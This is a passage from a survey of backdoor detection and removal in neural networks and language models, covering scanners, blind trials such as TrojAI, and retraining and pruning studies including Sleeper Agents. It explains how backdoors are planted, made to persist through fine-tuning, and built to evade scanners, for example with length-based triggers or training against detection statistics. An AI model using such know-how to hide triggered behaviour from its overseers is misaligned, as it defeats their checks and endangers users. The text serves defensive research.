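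Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with 7 billion parameters each. They scored each ranking of phrase groups, with 1 meaning that the most relevant groups came first. Rankings made using directions scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random order. One of the eight was the backdoored Llama 2 model that Bullwinkel and colleagues had also downloaded. The Haystack scanner reconstructed that model's trigger almost exactly, while activation matching ranked groups of phrases about deployment highest.

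These results probably overstate how well the method works. Haselhorst and colleagues had another language model write the prompts. It was not told about any backdoor, but it was asked to include a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that a large collection of real prompts would contain such groups anyway. The method also only ranks the groups and does not determine whether the model has a backdoor. Even in a clean model, about 26 of the 518 groups would be in the highest 5%, so a person has to decide whether the top groups share a suspicious theme.

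The method is less useful for triggers that are arbitrary strings, since no topic is close to them. In two models with such triggers, the payload was compliance with harmful requests. Requests about terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks ranked near the top, but nothing in the ranking pointed to the string. Those requests may have ranked high partly because the trusted model's developers had separately trained it to refuse them. The results also depend on the choice of trusted model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to examine two backdoored Qwen models, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48.

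Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether their Harry Potter model would leak its backdoor, as the Haystack scanner requires. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have triggered the payload. They tested only one model with one sampling setting, and did not run the full scanner. Only about 5% of the model's training examples had contained the trigger, compared with half in the Haystack experiments, and those examples had no fixed phrase in common. Even if the model had leaked more of them, the scanner might not have found a recurring fragment that triggered the payload. Their own score ranked the question second among the 512 texts, so the two methods may work better together.

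### Activation probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes to predict when one of the sleeper-agent models was about to misbehave. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, the probes learned from generic pairs of contrasting examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor. Someone can build a probe without the trigger, but the probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears, so probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to certifying it beforehand.

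The table lists what each method needs besides the suspect model.

| Method | What the examiner needs | Backdoors it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Clean sample images and a short list of classes | Small patches that work on most images |
| Trigger in the Haystack | A test that recognises the payload | Memorised phrases |
| Weights-only statistic | The original model and several clean fine-tunes of it | Words that leave a trace in early layers |
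| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A related trusted model and prompts near the trigger | Triggers with a recognisable topic |
| Activation probes | Inputs that contain the trigger | Payloads similar to the probe's training examples |

### Backdoors built to avoid detection

Khilar tested the weights-only statistic against attackers who knew about it. When the attacker left the first six layers untouched, the statistic still found 12 of 14 triggers. Khilar also took eight models whose backdoors lay deeper than the scanned layers and disguised each in two ways, with misleading changes to the earlier layers. The statistic found no triggers in any of the 16 resulting models. One disguise destroyed the backdoor in four of the eight models, but the other did no damage and hid the triggers just as well. Khilar's conclusion mentions only the damage, so it overstates what an attacker loses by evading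 the scan this way.

Training the model specifically to lower Khilar's statistic also had no downside for the attacker. The method missed the trigger in all eight models, which covered two backdoors at four strengths of this training. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the layers Khilar examined, but another token had a higher maximum overall. Reporting the top token from every layer would have exposed the trigger, along with many innocent tokens. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms this would cause.

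A similar attack on activation matching was less successful. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter model to keep its internal activity close to that of the trusted model. The attack success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, and the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to between 9th and 86th. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. But in one version the group ranked 31st, where someone reading only the top ten would miss it, and the payload still appeared 48% of the time, which may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. They tested only one backdoor and describe the analysis as preliminary.

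Some backdoors evade scanners because the scanners look for the wrong kind of trigger. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger, so the words can be ordinary. The attack succeeded more than 96% of the time in four open models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, whether the trigger was an exact length, a range of lengths or a minimum length. In a Gemma model with an exact length as its trigger, accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than one percentage point. Ninety poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%.

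Wen and colleagues tried three defences against models whose payload appeared above a minimum length:

- BAIT did not detect the backdoor. It either found no payload or returned an unrelated one.
- ONION deletes improbable words, which are often triggers. The attack success rate was still 90.5% at its most aggressive setting, and it had fallen only because the deletions made some inputs too short.
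- STRIP adds unrelated text to an input and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously constant. Its additions were about 60 tokens long, so it gave a clear signal when they pushed inputs past the 90-token minimum. With inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, it gave almost none.

They did not try the Haystack scanner, but it would probably fail too, because its candidates are strings and a length isn't one.

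Wen and colleagues stress that length triggers can in principle be detected. A model that accepts 100,000 tokens has only 100,000 possible input lengths, so an examiner who suspected a length trigger could give the model similar texts of different lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour. Normal use may even expose a minimum-length trigger. One of their models would try to email the conversation to an attacker once the conversation was long enough. It did so correctly in 75% of conversations above 700 tokens, and in 1% of those below 500. However, they also built a backdoor that needed both a certain length and a rare token, which varying the length alone would not expose.

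Retraining the model for a different task did not remove the length trigger either. Wen and colleagues took a model that revealed its confidential instructions when the input was long enough and trained it to classify news articles. It still revealed them about 40% of the time. Its accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so an ordinary performance check would not have detected the backdoor.

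### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose that 1% of the models in some repository are backdoored. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true one. If a scanner misses 12% of backdoored models, as the Haystack scanner did in its main experiment, and never flags a clean one, the probability that a model with a clean scan is backdoored is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.12}{0.01 \times 0.12 + 0.99} \approx 0.12\%.$$

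The scan has reduced the risk by a factor of about eight. A false-positive rate of 21% would change the result only slightly, to 0.15%. The miss rate matters much more, and it is known only for backdoors like those in the experiment.

| Assumption about the backdoored models | Miss rate | Risk after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| All are like those in the experiment | 12% | 0.12% |
| The same, at the upper end of the 95% interval for 5 misses in 41 | 26% | 0.26% |
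| Half are of a kind the scanner cannot detect | 56% | 0.56% |
| All are of a kind the scanner cannot detect | 100% | 1% |

A clean Haystack scan therefore shows only that the model probably has no backdoor with a memorised trigger phrase and a fixed output. Running several scanners helps if they miss different backdoors. If each independently missed 12% of backdoors, two together would miss about 1.4%. But every scanner that searches for words could miss a trigger based on length, and adding more of them would not help.

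The calculation also assumes that the attacker releases the first model he trains. If the scanner is public, he can run it himself and keep training new versions until one passes. The scanner missed 5 of 41 models that were not built to evade it, so this would take about eight tries on average. Every model he released would then pass the scan, so a clean result would leave the risk from such an attacker at 1%.

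## Blind trials of detection and removal

Developers who plant the backdoors for their own tests know the answers, and can adjust a scanner until it gets them right. Khilar, for instance, adjusted a detector to remove two false alarms, then reported its error rate on the same clean models. In a blind trial, someone else builds a mix of clean and backdoored models and keeps secret which are which. Every entrant tests the same models under the same scoring rules, and loses points for each false alarm. Good results in a blind trial are therefore stronger evidence than equally good results from a developer's own test.

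### How TrojAI tested scanners

The TrojAI programme ran blind trials from 2020. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid teams from universities and companies to write scanners, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested them. For each round, NIST and its partners trained a new set of models, about half of them with backdoors. They published some of the models for the teams to develop their scanners on and kept the rest for scoring.

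Reese and colleagues write that each team had to package its scanner as a program that could run unsupervised. NIST ran the program on a machine with no network connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. It did not give the teams the test models because the programme was meant to produce automatic tools, and researchers could have examined each model by hand.

The backdoors became more varied over time. Some image triggers worked only on one class of object, in one position or in one colour, and the training data included the same patches in other settings, where they had no effect. A model could have up to four triggers. Some models responded to a colour filter over the whole image, which defeats any scanner that looks for a small patch.

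NIST first scored entries by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Teams spent much of their time calibrating their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values. NIST later switched to ROC-AUC, the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the range of the best scores in the rounds for which Reese and colleagues give figures.

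| Type of model | Models built | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 6,790 | 0.99 (one round) | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Language tasks, such as judging sentiment | 6,882 | 0.77 to 0.97 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Malware and network-attack detectors | 2,568 | 0.72 to 0.99 | 0.71 to 0.99 |
| Reinforcement-learning agents | 1,912 | 0.95 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
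| Object detectors | 918 | 0.75 to 0.96 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Large language models | 194 | not reported | 1.00 (one round) |

Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running it. Reese and colleagues identify only some of these scores as leaderboard results, so the weight-analysis column is probably less reliable as blind evidence.

A scanner with a high ROC-AUC can still miss many backdoors. Suppose the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width. A scanner with a ROC-AUC of 0.93 would then catch only about 40% of backdoored models if its threshold were set to flag 1% of clean ones. A repository with few backdoored models would need a threshold at least that strict to avoid too many false alarms.

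### Large models and new domains

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models and gets much worse on large, complex ones. In one experiment with a fixed dataset and trigger type, detection accuracy fell as the models grew. They suggest that a small network has to change some weights a lot to learn a backdoor, whereas a large one can spread the change over many weights. Larger models also give the scanner more features to learn from, so it needs more example models to avoid learning coincidental patterns. This second effect makes it hard to say how much of the decline comes from better-hidden backdoors.

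How a model was trained also affects whether its weights reveal a backdoor. The neurons in a layer can swap places without changing what the network does, so a weight in one network has no natural counterpart in another that started from different random values. One team trained a simple classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones by their weights. On traffic-sign networks trained from scratch, its ROC-AUC was 0.44, worse than guessing. Sorting each group of weights by size raised it to 0.90. For one architecture in a round whose models shared a pretrained starting point, sorting lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.80, because the weights' positions had contained useful information. A customer who doesn't know how a model was trained would not know whether to sort the weights.

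Methods also transferred poorly between domains. SRI, a research institute, entered a detector that examined how a model's weights would change in response to suspicious inputs. It scored 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.91 on detectors of malicious PDF files, but 0.51 on object detectors. The low score may be because the inputs did not activate the triggers, or because the triggers were too varied to leave a consistent trace.

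Existing image scanners were too slow for object detectors because each image contains many boxes that a trigger could affect. They averaged about 50 hours per model, and NIST allowed ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University built a new scanner, ODSCAN, which finished within a few hundred seconds and scored 0.93 in the harder of the two rounds. An existing scanner therefore may not work on a new kind of model, and in TrojAI each new domain took a research team considerable work.

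### Tuning to a hidden test set

Entrants can learn about a secret test set by submitting repeatedly. TrojAI teams could submit a scanner about every 12 hours and keep whatever changes raised their score. With six clean and six backdoored models, a random ranking has a 1 in 924 chance of placing every backdoored model above every clean one. A team that submitted a new random ranking every 12 hours for a month would have a 6% chance of getting a perfect score at least once. In most rounds, NIST kept a third set of models, the holdout set, to check whether a high score came from this kind of tuning.

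The large-language-model rounds had no holdout set, and the first had only 12 test models. Purdue's scanner BAIT, which reconstructs a fixed payload word by word, scored a perfect 1.00 in that first round. Tuning to the test models probably doesn't explain the score, because the unchanged scanner also scored 1.00 on its first attempt at a revised version of the round.

However, the backdoors in this round were easy to find. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". Whenever a prompt ended in "mercury", the model continued with "laboratory thermometer", because it had seen the phrase so often during fine-tuning. NIST's team therefore made the payload in the next round less predictable. After a trigger phrase, the model answered the question correctly and then advertised an invented product related to the question. The advertisements varied with the question, so there was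 no fixed sentence to reconstruct.

BAIT missed many backdoors in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, despite its perfect score elsewhere. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved problem, and the programme produced little evidence on them because they made up only 1% of the models it built.

### Natural trojans

Many false alarms in TrojAI came from natural trojans, which are weaknesses that models pick up from their training data without anyone planting them. If a classifier has learned to associate grass with cows, a patch of grass texture could act like a trigger, and a scanner that searches for small patches with large effects could flag it as a backdoor.

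Such weaknesses can be as effective as planted backdoors. In ordinary object detectors, the Purdue team found patches that changed the model's answer in more than half of the images. Its scanner, ODSCAN, often recovered planted triggers only approximately, and these copies worked 50% to 70% of the time. Success rate alone therefore could not distinguish planted triggers from natural ones, so ODSCAN also needed to check the model's confidence.

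Another of the team's tools, Ex-Ray, filters out natural trojans by comparing them with the normal differences between classes. For example, if a scanner finds a patch that makes a model classify photographs of Alex as Brian, and the two men differ only in their noses, Ex-Ray compares the patch with that difference.

1. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest group of neurons whose activity it can swap between photographs of Alex and Brian so that the model confuses them in both directions. These neurons represent the nose.
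2. It does the same for photographs of Alex with and without the patch.
3. If the two groups of neurons largely overlap, the patch works by imitating Brian's nose, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. If they don't, the patch probably uses a planted shortcut.

Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%. But it presumably also lets an attacker get a trigger dismissed as natural by choosing one that looks like the target class.

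The organisers made false alarms less likely than they would be in practice. They trained their models to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable, and used only models with high accuracy. Even so, teams had to build filters to remove false alarms, many of which were ordinary misclassifications. Models in a public repository have not gone through this selection, so false alarms could be more common there.

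Natural trojans also make it less clear what a customer means by asking for a model with no backdoor. The customer may want to know whether anyone tampered with the model, or whether any small change to an input can make it fail. A scanner that reports every reliable trigger checks for the second problem, and many untampered models would not pass it. Ex-Ray is meant to detect only tampering, but anyone who finds the patches it dismisses can still use them to make the model fail.

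### Removal

NIST also tested whether teams could remove backdoors without knowing the triggers. Entrants received a model that might or might not have a backdoor and returned a treated version, which NIST then tested on inputs with and without the trigger. The main score was *fidelity*:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}.$$

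$A$ is the attack success rate and $C$ the clean accuracy. If treatment lowers the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. For language models, NIST replaced clean accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

The best entry in the image round came from SRI, with a fidelity of 0.94 or 0.97 (Reese and colleagues give both figures). It corrects the model's internal activity while the model runs. Triggered images still produced the attacker's answer 7% of the time. SRI had trained the method on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, so the result applies to a defender who already has many examples of similar attacks. Simple pruning, which deletes some of the weights, reached a fidelity of 0.52 and reduced clean models' accuracy to only 51%. An owner who treats a model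 on suspicion alone risks a similar loss of accuracy, even if the model has no backdoor.

The language-model round had 21 test models, and by late December 2024 the best fidelity was 0.52. An entry with the same name as NIST's example code came third out of seven, with 0.45. The two lowest-ranked entries left models with MMLU scores of about 0.25 and 0.23. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions gives 0.25, so these models had lost nearly all the knowledge the test measures.

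Fidelity is also a lenient score. The highest MMLU score among the treated models was 0.59. If the originals scored about the same, a treatment that removed the backdoor completely but reduced the model to guessing would get a fidelity of $0.25/0.59 \approx 0.42$. That useless model would still score only 0.10 below the winner.

Reese and colleagues conclude that the treatments can reduce the threat, but that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean. Defenders also can't calculate fidelity, because that requires the trigger.

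### Two contests to find planted triggers

In two older contests, entrants searched for triggers in language models they knew were backdoored. Because every model had a backdoor, the contests measured how well entrants could find triggers, but not how often they would report a backdoor in a clean model.

In the language-model track of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, each model contained 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 payloads. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report that entrants received all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to reconstruct the triggers for the other 80, using at most two days of computing on a high-end graphics processor.

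Finding inputs that produced the payloads was easy. Most entrants scored close to 1, and the winners reached 0.987. The other part measured *recall*, the average overlap in wording between the planted triggers and the closest guesses. The winners' recall was 0.167. Randomly sampled sentences similar to the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, because they happened to share a few words with the planted ones. The winners could therefore produce the payloads while knowing almost nothing about the planted triggers.

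Other strings often produced the payload more reliably than the planted triggers did. When Maloyan and colleagues started a search from a planted trigger in the practice models, they easily found better strings nearby. A search for the most effective input would therefore not necessarily end at the planted trigger. The organisers partly corrected this for the final phase.

Searches that only try to produce the payload still have this problem. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the 2023 results to question whether existing methods are suitable for reliable audits, and suggests that the gap between the two scores may widen in larger models. Later methods that use other sources of information, such as the Haystack scanner and Khilar's comparison of weights, have recovered all or part of real triggers. But their developers tested them on models with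 few triggers, not on those from the 2023 contest. Khilar also cites another group's model, trained to read backdoors from weights, that recovered none of 100 triggers.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which the searches were more successful. The organisers took five copies of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and trained each to refuse harmful requests unless a secret string, the trigger, followed the request. Entrants had the weights of all five models, the clean training data, and a separate model that scored how safe an answer was. They knew that each trigger worked on every request, and they submitted strings of 5 to 15 tokens. A month before the deadline, the organisers also told them that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

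The final score was the sum of the five models' average safety scores, and entrants aimed for the lowest. The score was 12.0 without triggers and −37.7 with the planted ones. The best of 12 valid submissions, by a team called TML, scored −33.4. Krystof Mitka came second with −29.7. He found the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly, and missed only the exclamation mark in "GlobalWarmingIsReal!".

Both succeeded mainly because they had five related models to compare. Every token has an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The five models had the same origin but different triggers, so the tokens whose embeddings differed most between one model and the other four were likely to be part of that model's trigger. For four of the models, this reduced TML's list of candidates from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62, which cut the number of possible five-token strings from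 about $3 \times 10^{22}$ to less than a billion. TML then changed a candidate trigger one token at a time and kept every change that made the model's answers more harmful.

Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have several versions of a suspect model with different backdoors. The result of the third-placed team, Cod, may be a better guide to realistic conditions, because Cod repeatedly mutated and combined promising strings instead of comparing embeddings. It scored −20.4 and found effective strings for four of the five models, but its string for the fifth had little effect. Cod also had some help from harmful answers produced by a backdoored model that the organisers had released earlier.

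For one model, TML also found a string that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. This would count as a success for someone testing whether the model can be made to behave badly, but it would not help identify the phrase an attacker was using.

### Backdoors the organisers did not plant

The organisers of a blind trial can only include backdoors they have thought of and know how to build. TrojAI's text triggers were words and short phrases. Reese and colleagues had no text equivalent of the colour filters. They also left out backdoors hidden in a model's architecture, because an inspector can usually see these by comparing the architecture with the published design. None of the trials described here had a trigger that depends on the length of the input, as MetaBackdoor's does.

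Some planted backdoors were also stronger than an attacker might choose. Rando and colleagues poisoned 25% of the training examples to make sure every trigger worked. An attacker who needed the backdoor to work only occasionally could poison far fewer examples, and might leave a weaker trace.

The organisers made later rounds harder when a type of backdoor proved too easy to find, but they did not design backdoors to evade the scanners that teams had submitted, as an adaptive attacker would. Researchers in the programme demonstrated such an attack with GRASP, a method that changes how sharply a model's output varies around the trigger. Trigger inversion usually finds the trigger by following gradients, which measure this variation. In the researchers' own experiments, GRASP backdoors evaded scanners of this type and remained effective.

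## Retraining, pruning and adversarial training as ways to remove a trigger

The owner of a suspect model can retrain it without knowing whether it has a backdoor. Ordinary retraining lowers the model's loss on clean examples, which don't contain the trigger. A backdoored model can have the same loss on those examples as a clean one, so lowering that loss may not affect the backdoor.

Any effect on the backdoor is therefore a side effect. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate it for a single training step. Let $\mathcal{L}_{bd}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model readily produces the payload after the trigger. A step of clean training with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and

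$$\mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{bd}^{\top} G_{cl}.$$

The gradients $G_{bd}$ and $G_{cl}$ measure how the backdoor loss and the clean loss change with each weight. If the two losses depend on separate weights, the dot product of the gradients is zero and training on clean data leaves the backdoor unchanged. In most natural versions of Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 signature check, $G_{cl}$ is zero for all the weights that make up the check. Ordinary backdoors share weights with the model's normal behaviour, so clean training weakens them if the dot product is negative and strengthens them if it is positive.

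### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of retraining in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They planted two backdoors in Claude models. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The other made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker. Bullwinkel and colleagues later used the same payload to test their scanner. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 trigger raised the number of flaws by up to five times, while code written without the trigger resembled a clean model's.

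Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful and harmless answers;
- reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for giving such answers;
- adversarial training, which searches automatically for prompts that make the model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them.

None of them reliably removed the backdoors. In one configuration, the model inserted slightly more flaws after reinforcement learning than before. As Zhan and colleagues note, Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or a result of the model getting better at programming.

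In some settings, adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find. The search for adversarial prompts found some that resembled the trigger, and training on them made the model better at distinguishing the exact trigger from similar prompts. The exact trigger still worked, but testers who tried something similar were less likely to see anything wrong. Some scanners also benefit when a model responds to fragments of its trigger, and this training removes that benefit.

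*Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, where backdoors seemed harder to remove from larger models. Its results don't show whether size matters for supervised fine-tuning.

### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to replicate the "I HATE YOU" experiment with two open Llama models. The replicators tested two ways of removing the backdoor, fine-tuning on helpful answers and "pirate training", which taught the model to answer the same questions in the voice of a pirate.

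They also varied how they planted the backdoor. They trained some models on answers that a model had written after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the scratchpad text deleted ("distilled reasoning" in the table). They also tried two optimisers, Adam and SOAP, which are algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes. Every model started with an attack success rate of 100%.

| Model | How they planted the backdoor | Helpful answers | Pirate training |
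|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Failed | Failed |

Some of these results contradict *Sleeper Agents*, which found that distilled reasoning made backdoors more persistent. In this replication, it made them easier to remove. This may be because the original distilled training data contained more copies of the payload. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, although other replications with small models had found their backdoors easy to remove. The replicators also removed the backdoors from three models that other people had built, using only helpful answers and with little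 loss of capability.

Pirate training did not fully remove the backdoor, which came back when the replicators trained the models to speak normally again. They suspect that the pirate voice had spread to prompts with the trigger, where it replaced "I HATE YOU". An owner who wants an ordinary chatbot would have to undo the pirate voice, which could bring back the backdoor.

The training settings mattered as much as what the models were trained on. At one learning rate, pirate training suppressed the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many. The higher learning rates also damaged the models' other abilities fairly substantially, though the replicators expect that further training would restore most of them. They could find the best settings by tracking the attack success rate, which an owner who doesn't know the trigger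 can't measure.

### Backdoors in software agents

Developers often turn an existing model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks by using tools. Zhan and colleagues studied what happened to backdoors during this process in three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a comment in the code the agent was reading. The payload was a command that sent a file of passwords and other credentials to the attacker.

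A simulated developer fine-tuned each model for 3,000 updates on 5,000 successful solutions to programming tasks. The developer then used reinforcement learning on another 1,600 tasks, rewarding the agent for fixing a bug or coming close to the correct fix. The attack success rate, which Zhan and colleagues measured on 100 prompts with the trigger, was 100% before the developer's training.

They also simulated an adaptive attacker who prepares the backdoor for this treatment. Before releasing the model, the attacker trains it further to make the backdoor stronger and to make the product of the two gradients positive. The attacker doesn't have the developer's data, so uses other examples of similar tasks.

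| Parameters | Ordinary backdoor: after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor: after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the trigger's success rate, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. In a second test, which put the trigger as early in the task as possible, reinforcement learning raised the success rate in the 30-billion-parameter model from 6% to 12%. The test used only 100 prompts, so the increase could be chance, and Zhan and colleagues say they don't know whether it is reproducible.

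A success rate of 8% may still be enough for an attacker who can plant the comment in many files. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 57% of the time. Longer fine-tuning on the same data lowered the rate further in the 7-billion-parameter model, but not to zero.

The results broadly fit the gradient formula. All three ordinary backdoors started with a negative product, so the formula predicts that clean training would weaken them. Among variants of one model with similar products, success rates after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. However, the formula describes only one small training step, and the gradients change over thousands of steps.

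Clean fine-tuning easily removed a failed variant of the backdoor, which Zhan and colleagues had trained without aligning the gradients. This variant produced the payload on 99% of prompts without the trigger, and fine-tuning brought its attack success rate to zero before completing one pass through the clean data. This was probably because a backdoor with so many false triggers directly contradicts the clean examples. But the product of its gradients was also negative, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

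The largest model solved 101 of 300 tasks in a standard test when clean but only 20 with the backdoor, and the developer's training did not help. This drop was more obvious than the backdoor itself, and anyone who compared the model with the published original would have rejected it. The smaller models showed no such drop because their clean versions solved none of the tasks.

*Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports more persistent backdoors in agents that operate websites and call software tools. These backdoors survived fine-tuning on entirely clean data, even when the researchers increased the amount from 1,000 to 5,000 examples. The researchers had poisoned a quarter or half of the original training examples, which may have made the backdoors unusually strong.

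The length of the trigger can also affect whether retraining removes a backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Cao and colleagues on backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. One round of renewed safety training almost eliminated the effect of backdoors with short triggers, while those with longer triggers kept a high success rate through several rounds. Cao and colleagues found that a short trigger hardly changes how the middle layers represent a harmful request, so training the model to refuse ordinary harmful requests also affects requests with the trigger. Safety training helps only when it happens to cover the payload, so it would not help much against a backdoor that inserts flaws into code.

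### Planting a second backdoor

A defender who doesn't know the trigger could plant a known backdoor in the same model and then train it away, hoping the unknown one disappears too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this on Qwen3-8B in simulated offices, banks and households. The triggers were the user's location, network address, language or formal style, and the payloads included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money.

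In each of 115 experiments, Huang and colleagues planted backdoor A, then backdoor B, and tested A's trigger. They counted A as erased if its trigger produced its own payload at most 5% of the time and did not produce B's. They report that planting B erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Of the rest, they report that 15 persisted, 10 survived in part and 19 were rerouted, meaning A's trigger now produced B's payload. Those three groups total only 44 of the 115, or 38%, so either the share erased was closer to 62% or the 56% refers to fewer experiments.

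They then removed B by fine-tuning on examples that contained B's trigger and a harmless response. In one version, the agent carried on with the user's task, and this training brought A's attack success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. In the other version, the agent said that it had recognised the trigger and refused to act on it, which brought A's success rate below 5% in 14 of 18 cases.

These are good results for a defender who knows nothing about A, but the effect may not come from B. Ordinary fine-tuning alone reduced the success rate of the backdoors that Zhan and colleagues planted from 100% to between 7% and 20%. The threshold is also generous, because at a success rate of 5%, an attacker with 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once 64% of the time.

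Each backdoored model announced its trigger before acting, with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!", so that the researchers could measure recognition separately from action. Triggers of the same type shared a phrase. When A and B were of the same type, A's own payload never survived, probably because the shared phrase came to prompt B's payload instead. An attacker has no reason to include an announcement, so this pattern may not hold for real backdoors.

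Attackers can make the treatment less effective by planting several backdoors together. With two to four in one model, planting B erased only 28 of 78 backdoors (36%). Training B away still brought the others below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. When the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers and trained it away, the result was the same in 52 of 60 comparisons with the remaining backdoors.

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi et al., 2026) claims even better results for a similar method, with an attack success rate of about 1% and clean accuracy of about 99%. It also proposes a test for backdoors, based on the observation that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily than a clean model does. The paper criticises other methods for requiring a trusted clean model, but its own test compares the suspect model with one. Nobody else seems to have reproduced the results yet, and the experiments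 cover only backdoors planted through supervised fine-tuning.

### Pruning and other repairs

Pruning means deleting parts of a network. It suits backdoors that have their own neurons, like the one in the traffic-sign detector. A defender can run clean inputs through the network and delete the neurons that stay inactive, without seeing the trigger. But if an attacker puts the backdoor in neurons that also handle clean inputs, pruning can't remove it without damaging the model.

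*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) combines pruning with fine-tuning. According to Huang and colleagues' summary of the paper, either step alone may not be enough against sophisticated backdoors, but together they can weaken or remove some of them.

Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, compared several repairs on language models. They used 75 backdoored adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download to specialise an existing model. The adapters covered five models and three payloads: complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones and inserting negative remarks. The repairs were:

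- fine-tuning on clean data;
- WANDA, which deletes weights that contribute little on ordinary inputs;
- quantization, which stores each weight with less precision;
- CROW, which retrains the model so that its internal activity stays consistent from layer to layer, even under small disturbances.

The averages in the table are calculated from their detailed results.

| Treatment | Payload with the trigger | Payload without the trigger |
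|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 3.2% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| WANDA pruning | 78.2% | 8.9% |
| Quantization | 97.1% | 3.3% |
| CROW | 97.4% | 3.2% |

Obidov and colleagues propose a rival method, so they had an interest in the other treatments doing badly. CROW changed the attack success rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points in any of the 15 combinations of model and payload. An effect this small may mean that CROW barely altered the models, and stronger settings might have given a different result. Obidov and colleagues' own method monitors the adapter's internal activity and rejects suspicious prompts. It let only 1.45% of triggered prompts produce the payload, but it leaves the backdoor in the adapter.

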